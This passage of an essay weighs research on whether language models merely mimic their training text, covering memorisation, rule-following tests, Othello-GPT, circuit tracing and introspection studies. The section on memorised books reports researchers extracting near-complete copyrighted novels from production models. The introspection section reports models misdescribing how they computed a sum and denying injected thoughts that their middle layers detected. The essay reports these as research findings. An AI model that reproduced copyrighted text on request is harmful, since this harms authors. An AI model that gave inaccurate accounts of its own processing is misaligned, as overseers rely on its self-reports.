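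So even fairly well-trained models owe a lot to simple statistics, or at least often agree with them. Some agreement is unavoidable, because any good predictor will reflect the fact that some words are more common than others. The surface-statistics account has more trouble explaining the direction of change. The largest models were already ahead on standard benchmarks when the fit was falling, which suggests that their advantage comes from something the three measures miss. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found a similar trend, with the correlation between models' predictions and 5-gram scores falling from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for the models people use today.

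### Memorised books

Models sometimes copy at great length. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word. In most of their experiments, though, the output followed part of the first chapter and then often drifted from the book. The researchers describe their results as a loose lower bound on how much the models had memorised.

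*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely a model is to continue a passage from a book with exactly the right 50 tokens. The results varied widely across 200 books and 14 models. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 seemed to have memorised most of several books, and a few of them completely, while smaller models had memorised less. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised some of the same passages, probably because those passages also appear in many places outside the book.

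Looking only for exact matches misses some copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counted continuations within five small edits of the original. For one passage, the measured probability was zero for an exact copy but 86% for a near copy. Llama 2 had memorised far more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, and its largest version had memorised the most.

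Language models reproduce strings from their training text in some of their output, but they can't do so in most of it, because a model is much smaller than the text it trains on. Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 15 trillion training tokens take up around 60 terabytes at four bytes each. Even if the model could compress text to a tenth of its size, its parameters could hold only about 2% of the training text, with no room for anything else. Memorisation is also most likely for text that appears many times, so it should help least with questions nobody has asked before. When a model is tested on a famous puzzle, though, its answer may well come from memory.

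### Counting combinations of skills

A model could also recombine things more abstract than strings, such as the skills of using a metaphor or drawing a conclusion from a general rule. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text requires a random handful of skills, and that a model predicts the text badly if it lacks one of them. Under these assumptions, halving a model's errors should make it about as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. For example, a model that fails at 10% of skills fails at about 19% of pairs. If its failure rate on single skills drops to 5%, it fails at about 10% of pairs. It can reach this level without having seen most of the pairs in training.

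Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned this into a test called Skill-Mix, in which a model has to combine randomly chosen skills in a few sentences about a randomly chosen topic. For example, it might have to write a short text about gardening that contains a metaphor, an excuse and a piece of everyday physics. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose five skills out of 1,000, so the researchers argued that GPT-4 was probably combining skills in ways it had never seen, which a stochastic parrot could not do.

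The strength of this argument depends on how many skills an ordinary passage uses. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage showed exactly five skills, the passages would cover less than 2% of the combinations of five skills. But a passage that shows ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 150 billion such passages could cover every combination four times. Including topics partly restores the argument, because with 100 topics there are about 8 × 10¹⁴ different tasks, and even the ten-skill passages would cover less than 5% of them.

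Other assumptions are harder to check. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate skill, and real skills don't occur independently, since a persuasive speech is likely to contain both a metaphor and an appeal to emotion. Yu and colleagues also used language models to grade the answers. A writer can also put a metaphor in one clause and an excuse in the next without really combining them. The test is good evidence against the view that models can only repeat combinations they have seen, but a defender of mimicry can still say that models learned each pattern separately and also learned to put patterns side by side.

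### Invented languages

A test that separates following a rule from following familiar patterns needs rules that conflict with those patterns. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) invented small languages with such rules in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They were testing what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that a model's behaviour can be fully explained by which tokens occur together and similar surface patterns. Their prompts described the rules in English and gave no examples of a correct answer.

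They tested GPT-4o (though their table of models lists the older GPT-4), OLMo 2 32B, the base model Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3 32B both with and without written reasoning. For each of seven rules, they collected 50 separate answers from each of these five configurations.

Three of the rules involve stories. The baseline prompt asks for a story in English. The second lists pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "xj" and "qv", but still asks for an ordinary English story. The third presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. If models merely repeated unusual text from the prompt, the second and third prompts should lead to similar output.

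Two more rules require the model to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". The stricter version also requires the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main one. Verbs that appear close together in English are usually related, so this instruction goes against a strong pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues scored how similar the two verbs were, from about 0 for unrelated verbs to 1 for the closest match.

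The remaining two rules are translation tasks with an answer key. In one, the model translates between two invented languages. The ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language but the future tense in the second, so a model that copies the endings gets the tenses wrong. The second language also describes family relationships in terms of time, so John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John".

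The other translation task turns English into digits and punctuation, using about 17 instructions. For example, a zero replaces the space between words, 8 means "cat", 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes a word female or a verb past tense, and an exclamation mark means someone is happy. "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." becomes "354075608095!-3408607095#-".

The table gives each model's median result. The story figures for Llama, and for Qwen without reasoning, come from raw output, which can include repetitions of the prompt.

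| Model | Rare pairs when only listed | Rare pairs when used as a language | Verb similarity, "irrelevant" | Verb similarity, "unrelated" | Similarity to the correct digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 57% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 2.1% | 63% | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 4.2% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.06 or less |
| OLMo | 0.6% | 71% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0 |
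| Llama (base model) | 0% | 0.04% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0 |

The story results show that seeing the letter pairs isn't enough to make most models use them. The results are fairly weak evidence of anything deeper, because a random jumble of the listed pairs would score as well as a real story, and the words "English story" in a prompt are a strong surface cue for English.

The verb results are more interesting because no word in the prompt specifies which verb to add. To go from a similarity of 0.9 to 0.2, a model needs some information about which verbs are related, and has to use it to avoid related verbs instead of choosing them as usual. But the first verb prompt also asked for an irrelevant verb, and the models added close relatives of the main verb. They followed the instruction only when it was strongly emphasised. GPT-4o also made some odd mistakes, such as "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter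 dearly", where it chose an unrelated verb but marked the wrong one.

In the translation tasks, the researchers mainly checked whether answers were closer to the key than random strings were. On the letter task, a model could pass this test by copying bits of the prompt, which contains the roots of the verbs. Exact answers are much better evidence. Qwen with reasoning produced some on both tasks, and on the letter task it was often wrong by only one letter. The answer to the digit task is 26 characters long and uses 11 different symbols, so the odds of producing it by chance are about 1 in 10²⁷, even for someone who knew which symbols to use.

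The models are also unlikely to have seen the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' index to search eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. Only one string had any matches, and these came from unrelated pages about embroidery files and email links. The collections include OLMo's training data but not everything the other companies used. An n-gram model built from the same collections also failed to predict the correct translations.

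The base model's results were weaker throughout. Llama used the rare pairs no more reliably when told to write in them than when the prompt only listed them. It marked 68 verbs under the first verb rule, compared with over 1,000 in every other setting. Its verbs did become less similar under the stricter rule, and it beat random strings on the letter task but not on the digit task. Post-training may create much of the ability to follow such rules, or it may make an existing ability easier to bring out, and testing a single base model isn't enough to tell which.

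Qwen gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same parameters with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised its median score on the digit task from 0.06 or less to 0.65. The model could evidently apply the rules, but only rarely without writing out its reasoning.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim that at least some output requires more than surface patterns, and the exact translations are enough to support this. They don't claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding, and they don't identify what the models represent internally. They accept that everything in their study counts as pattern matching if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract.

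### Errors that follow frequency

The models found the digit language much harder than the one with letters, which partly fits the surface-statistics account. Some earlier studies found this kind of dependence on familiar text in much simpler tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by a fixed amount. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

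This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just carrying out the procedure. But the 13% is evidence that it did some decoding, since nobody could guess an unlikely sentence from word patterns alone. GPT-4 seems to have decoded the letters imperfectly and filled the gaps with likely wording, much as a person does when reading bad handwriting. McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better on unusual versions of tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

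*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on altered school mathematics problems. Changing the numbers in a familiar problem lowered models' scores, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered them by up to 65%. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. As the surface-statistics account predicts, several models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total, presumably because a remark like that in a school problem usually calls for subtraction.

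These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and some of the weaknesses they show have since shrunk considerably. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues, who created the test, meant each puzzle to be unfamiliar so that memorised answers would be of little use. They reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test.

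The next version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in interactive environments. ARC Prize reported that leading models scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In November, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

Developers know about these tests and may train on similar puzzles, which would make the puzzles more familiar than they were in 2025 and probably explains some of the increase. But a model that has practised on other grids still has to find the rule in a new one. Models with high scores may still do better on material that is common in their training data. People also make more mistakes with unfamiliar material, and we don't conclude from this that they can't follow rules.

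### Answers that were in no training text

Somebody already knew the answers to all the tests so far. In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have been in the training text because nobody had found them.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians had written about the problem for 80 years without finding a disproof, and many expected the conjecture to be true. A model that simply continued what they had written would have been more likely to defend the conjecture than to refute it.

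The Jacobian conjecture is about sets of polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. Roughly, it states that other polynomial formulas can undo the change if the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the formulas stretch space, is the same everywhere and isn't zero. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. One can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

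These results are surely recombinations too, in some sense. The proof and the counterexample consist of familiar symbols, and mathematicians build nearly all new proofs from known techniques. How much calling them recombinations explains depends on what the model is supposed to have recombined.

If the model recombined tokens, the claim is true, but it applies equally to everything Erdős wrote. If it recombined phrases that tend to occur together, the claim would explain why the output looks like mathematics but not why the determinant comes out constant, because changing one coefficient in the formulas would usually ruin the counterexample without making it look less plausible. If the model recombined ideas and techniques, the claim may well be right, but almost none of the enormous number of possible combinations work, so something has to pick out the ones that do.

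A person or a program can do some of this selection outside the model by checking many attempts and discarding the failures. But checking only helps if a correct attempt turns up within a feasible number of tries, and Tao's remark suggests that blind guessing would not have produced one. The model must therefore have favoured promising combinations over others that looked equally mathematical. To explain these results, a recombination account has to include some process in the model that is sensitive to whether the mathematics works, and n-gram counts do not provide one.

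## What the model computes between input and output

Researchers can look for such a process directly, because they can record every number a neural network computes, change any of them, and run the network again, which nobody can do with a brain. The search is still difficult because a large model produces millions of these numbers for every token, all unlabelled.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that learns to read one fact from a network's activations. Suppose that in a story Anna hands a key to Ben, and researchers want to know whether a model tracks who has it. They run the model on thousands of such stories, record its activations, and train the probe to identify who has the key from the activations alone. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain that information.

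A model may not use the information that a probe reads from its activations. Activations carry traces of everything in the input, so a probe can work out an answer that the model never computes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read the squares of a game board from an untrained network with random parameters. The probes misread about 26% of the squares, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty", even though the network wasn't using a board.

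Researchers therefore intervene. They leave the story unchanged, edit the model's activations until the probe reads "Anna" instead of "Ben", and let the model finish. If it now writes that Anna unlocks the door, its output depends on the activations they edited. The edit is unlikely to have simply damaged the model, because damage usually produces worse text, not the one answer that would be right if the fact were different.

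*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known example, a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affects the output, but the effect is crude. A stricter test needs a setting in which researchers know exactly what the output should change to.

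### A board inside a network trained on moves

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Each move was a token such as "C5", and the training data included no description of the board.

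The surface-statistics account predicts that the network learns which moves tend to follow which. This would work for openings, but there are over 24 million ways to play the first ten moves, and a game can last sixty. Later in the game, the network should often suggest illegal moves, because legality depends on the colours of the discs, which the tokens don't include. The account also predicts that the network has no internal representation of the board that could be changed.

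The model's top suggestion was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

Their probes misread as few as 1.7% of the squares. The probes had to be nonlinear, which made them small networks themselves, because linear probes, which only add up activations with fixed weights, were wrong over 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network represents discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, while the earlier linear probes had been trained to tell black from white. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine" and "yours" were over 99% accurate.

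Li and colleagues then changed the colour of one disc in the network's activations and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well for positions that can't arise in a legal game, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is especially hard to explain with surface statistics, because there are no statistics about what follows an impossible position. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

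The way the network works out the board is less impressive. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule is that if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors. Other parts of the network respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely legal early on. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often works out the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board.

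In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) matched 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer to short rules about the board. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases, compared with 9% when a different pattern made the move legal. The model therefore uses these rules to predict legal moves, but evidently does not rely on them alone.

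Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game has up to sixty moves, so it can't apply a single disc-flipping rule after every move, as a programmer's code would. A patchwork of rules may be close to the best it can do. But these rules are still about which squares are occupied and by whom, not about which tokens tend to follow each other.

### Chaining two facts and planning a rhyme

Othello-GPT is tiny and does only one task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, which are units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced how these features affect each other, then tested their hypotheses by intervening on the original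 model.

Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The surface-statistics account explains the original answer by how often "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" appear together. If that were the full explanation, the model wouldn't need to represent Texas, and changing such a representation wouldn't affect its answer. The account was partly right, though, because they also found a shortcut that led straight from Dallas to Austin.

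The longer route from input to output uses the result of one lookup as the input to another. This is a simple form of reasoning that a table of word counts can't do, though a defender of the stochastic parrot account could fairly describe it as two associations in a row.

In another experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same features to find the opposite in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the language, without changing the rest of the computation. The three prompts share no words, so the overlap in features is hard to explain by which tokens occur near each other.

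Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model can plan a rhyme before it writes the line, although they had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. They gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In one poem that they tested token by token, changing the same features anywhere other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

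These examples are selected successes. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan the rhymes in the other poems or their tools failed to detect the planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also far weaker than today's leading models, which may well work differently.

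### Exact and approximate arithmetic

The clearest example of a learned algorithm comes from modular addition. Addition modulo 12 works like a clock, where seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. Researchers usually train networks with a larger modulus, such as 113, and hold back most of the possible sums for testing.

Counting does worse than chance on sums held back from training. If the training data doesn't include "40 + 95 =", the backoff rule drops the 40 and looks at what followed "95 =" in other sums. Every other first number gives a different answer, so the correct answer, 22, never appears there, and the counts give it a probability of zero.

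Small networks also memorise the training sums at first. Much later, they can suddenly start getting new ones right, which researchers call grokking. Beckmann and Queloz write that the network usually becomes simpler when this happens, as if it had replaced a long list with a short rule.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and several colleagues worked out one such rule. The network turns each number into an angle, like the hand of a clock, and stores the cosine and sine of the angle. It then combines two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry:

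cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a 12-hour clock, nine is 270° and seven is 210°. The formulas give a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which belong to 120°, or four o'clock. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result, so the right answer gets the highest score, 1. With 113 hours, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score. The network therefore does the calculation at several speeds, with larger angles between neighbouring numbers, and adds up the scores. Its answers got worse when any of the speeds it used was removed, but not when the unused speeds were.

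That network only had to learn addition, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku learned much else and adds in a messier way. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither group computes the whole sum, and the second relies on a memorised addition table, as most people do for the last digit.

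The model's arithmetic tricks are quite general, even though they seem to support critics who say that models rely on a collection of tricks. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in a list of citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started from 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which would not have happened if the model were recalling a memorised citation.

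The model described its own method incorrectly. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. Textbooks explain addition this way, so the mimicry account fits the model's explanation well but not its calculation.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

A network can also predict well without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it a little further to predict forces and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each sample of data, and none was Newton's. The same search found the right law when they applied it to a model that had been given the true state of each system.

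In 2024, Vafa and another group had trained transformers on directions for routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models suggested was possible, but the map implied by their routes included streets that don't exist, and some models often got lost when the researchers forced them to take a detour.

Prediction alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned how its world works. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the positions of planets for over a thousand years using circles on circles, without a law of gravity. The orbit network may have done something similar, since an accurate ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next. These networks were trained on only one kind of data, while a large language model is trained on text that includes many explanations of Newton's law. But the results show why it matters that researchers tested Othello-GPT's board by intervening,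 rather than just inferring it from the model's legal moves.

### Detecting changes to their own activations

The false account of carrying the 1 raises the question of whether a model's reports about itself ever depend on what happens inside it. Models are trained on many descriptions of people noticing their own thoughts, so they could produce such reports without noticing anything.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations. Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a vector that roughly represents dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. The prompt was the same with and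 without an injection, so a model that was only imitating people who introspect should have answered the same way both times.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. A response counted only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random vectors were detected less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength.

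Lindsey also put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it was more likely to say it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended on those activations as well as the text.

Later experiments suggest the ability is real but narrow. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections at the best layer, but it named at most 14% correctly at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three quarters of the time. They conclude that models can tell that something is unusual but mostly guess what it is. They found little evidence that injections made the models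 say yes to plain questions whose answer was no, but Qwen did sometimes say yes to absurd questions framed like the original test. At one setting, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

In small models, injections may cause a more general bias toward answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections pushed Llama 3.1 8B toward "yes" even when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

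Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more serious objection. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed Lindsey's test, often still reported an injected thought. Even when given a choice between a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Detecting that something is odd would be enough to pass the original test. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing it doesn't show that models can introspect, though they don't rule out that models can.

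*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) examined how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects injections into its activations. It found "gate" features that make the model answer "no" by default, and earlier features that respond to unusual activations and switch the gates off. Removing an internal direction linked to refusals raised detection from 11% to 64%, though false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. This suggests that training models to deny having thoughts hides some of their ability to detect injections. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a Qwen model denied injections even though its middle layers showed signs of detecting them. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms.

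Base models couldn't detect injections, since they reported them about as often when there weren't any as when there were. In the open model OLMo, training on demonstrations didn't produce this ability, but training on pairs of better and worse responses did. When Macar and colleagues trained the model to imitate only the better response from each pair, the ability didn't appear. These are the most relevant results for the mimicry account, because imitating good answers wasn't enough and the model needed the comparison with bad ones.

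*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models that also accept images. Only Gemma 3 27B named injected concepts more often than the injection alone would explain. It named them 35% of the time, compared with 3% when it was just prompted for the first word that came to mind, and it had only three false alarms in 972 trials. But when the picture showed a different object, its success rate fell to 3%, and stronger injections often made it report seeing things that weren't in the picture. So a model's report can depend on its internal state and still be wrong about what that state is.

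### What this means for the Markovian and unreasoning claims

The Othello experiments refute the Markovian claim as people usually mean it. Whether the disc on D4 is black can depend on a move made forty tokens earlier. Changing the network's record of that disc changes its predictions, even though the tokens stay the same. A model that relied only on which tokens follow which others would have no such record.

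Whether it is right to call language models unreasoning depends on which operation they are said to lack. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached a conclusion through an intermediate result when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Marcus asks for rules that operate on variables, and the evidence for those is mixed. The clock network applies one procedure to any two numbers, and Haiku's circuit for opposites worked with whichever word and language the researchers inserted. But Othello-GPT seems to have separate rules for different squares where one general rule would do, as Marcus would expect. It still played legally 99.99% of the time, so a model can perform surprisingly well without general rules.

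Someone who thinks understanding requires grounding can accept all of this. Othello-GPT has never seen a disc, and a mirror-image board would produce the same lists of moves, so it couldn't have learned from its training which way round a real board is. It is like the octopus that has worked out an accurate map of the island but couldn't recognise the beach. Interventions show how a network's internal states affect each other and its output, but connecting those states to actual discs requires something outside the network.

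Accountability is even further from this kind of evidence, because it depends on laws and contracts and not on anything inside the model.

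## Working on conceptual problems

Anyone who can do the algebra can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but nobody can check a definition of lying that way. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no accessible answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. The question of whether humans have free will is conceptual, but the question of whether a chemical causes cancer is not, even if it is hard to answer.

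Conceptual questions are hard for language models partly because developers can't reward correct answers when nobody knows what they are. The training text also helps less than it does with arithmetic, because it contains plenty of bad philosophy, often written in the same confident tone as good philosophy. A model that predicts this text well has to be able to produce both kinds.

The definition "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true" is too broad, because an actor who announces that he is the Prince of Denmark fits it but isn't lying. Adding that the speaker must want to be believed rules out the actor. But it also makes the definition too narrow, because most people would say that a guilty defendant who denies everything in court is lying, even if he knows that nobody will believe him.

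A mimic of philosophical prose would produce the kinds of cases that come up in discussions of lying. It might well offer an actor as a counterexample even after the definition had been revised to exclude actors, because they are common in such discussions. A participant in the argument has to work out what the current wording implies about a case and compare that with what people would ordinarily say. This difference should be easier to see with a new definition than with a famous one, where a model may remember the standard objections.

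### The counterexample game

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play a game that philosophy students sometimes play. One person defines a concept, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions for 20 concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then produced a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and so on. The instructions ruled out switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial, or merely listing exceptions.

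Claude Opus 4.5 played six ten-round games against itself for each concept, for a total of 1,200 cycles of counterexample and repair. In another 6,000 cycles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds per game. In half of all the games, the models saw only the current definition. In the other half, they also saw every earlier counterexample and repair.

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from the earlier rounds, without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32% as valid. Opus judged the same 60 and accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a human rater and Opus disagreed, Opus was the one that accepted the counterexample.

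The raters also often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of people, and from 0.23 to 0.46 for a person and Opus. So Opus was about as good as another philosopher at picking out the better counterexamples, but it was far more lenient.

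One of the good counterexamples was to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun". Opus described a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Poker is still a game when he plays it, so the definition is too narrow, and all five people and Opus accepted the case. For another definition of "game", the proposed counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules is a game, though the fifth found it plausible. Opus accepted it, arguing that developmental psychologists and game theorists count make-believe as a game, and that people ordinarily call it one too.

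The appeal to ordinary usage is reasonable, since children do talk about "playing a game of pretend". But the appeal to game theorists isn't, because they study situations with definite players, options and payoffs, which makes them an odd authority on games without rules. A mimic could mention them just because the phrase "game theorists" sounds relevant to a discussion of games.

Opus rejected some of its own counterexamples. One definition of "neighbor" required close proximity, and the supposed counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. Opus and the human raters said that two miles can be close in the countryside, so the definition already covers the case.

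The counterexamples got worse as the games went on. By Opus's own lenient standard, 69% were valid in the first round, 42–50% in the next two, and 17–30% from the sixth round to the tenth. In the mixed games, validity fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after the first two rounds and no better after that. Many definitions had turned into lists of special cases, which the instructions were meant to prevent.

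The mimicry account predicts a decline like this. Philosophers have discussed many short definitions of common concepts, but nobody has discussed a 95-word definition put together by three language models, so the models have no familiar objections to reuse. Perfect reasoners would show some decline too, because every good repair removes a flaw and the models had to produce a counterexample each round whether or not a good one was left. This second explanation is less convincing because the definitions did not keep improving.

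Seeing the earlier moves didn't help either. In Opus's games, 35% of counterexamples were valid with the history and 36% without it, though someone following the argument should benefit from knowing which objections have already been dealt with. The definitions of "expert" also kept changing back and forth. The requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know a lot, was added or dropped about four times per game. The repairs seem to have dealt with the latest counterexample by undoing what earlier repairs had fixed.

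Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge that they didn't have people play the same game. They note that philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, but that involved many people, years of work and the freedom to give up on a bad approach. After Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples to the usual definition of knowledge in 1963, philosophers spent decades writing longer and longer definitions without agreeing on one. If five graduate students produced 95-word definitions after 50 rounds, the same result from models would hardly be evidence for mimicry. Without that comparison, we can't estimate well how likely the decline would be if the models were genuine participants.

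### Aunt Dahlia and the is–ought gap

Cooper and colleagues tested a different skill, judging other people's arguments. They reason that it is easier to agree on whether an argument is good than on whether its conclusion is true. For example, philosophers may never agree on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total good. But they can agree that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of good are infinite, and that this objection is nearly irrelevant if the person defending the view was only talking about finite cases.

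The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics from ethics and decision theory to politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers rated each critique from 0 to 1 for how central the point it attacks is, how successful the attack is, how correct and clear the critique is, and how good it is overall. Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five others rated fewer.

One position claims to infer what ought to be the case from what is the case, which many philosophers, following David Hume, consider impossible:

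1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
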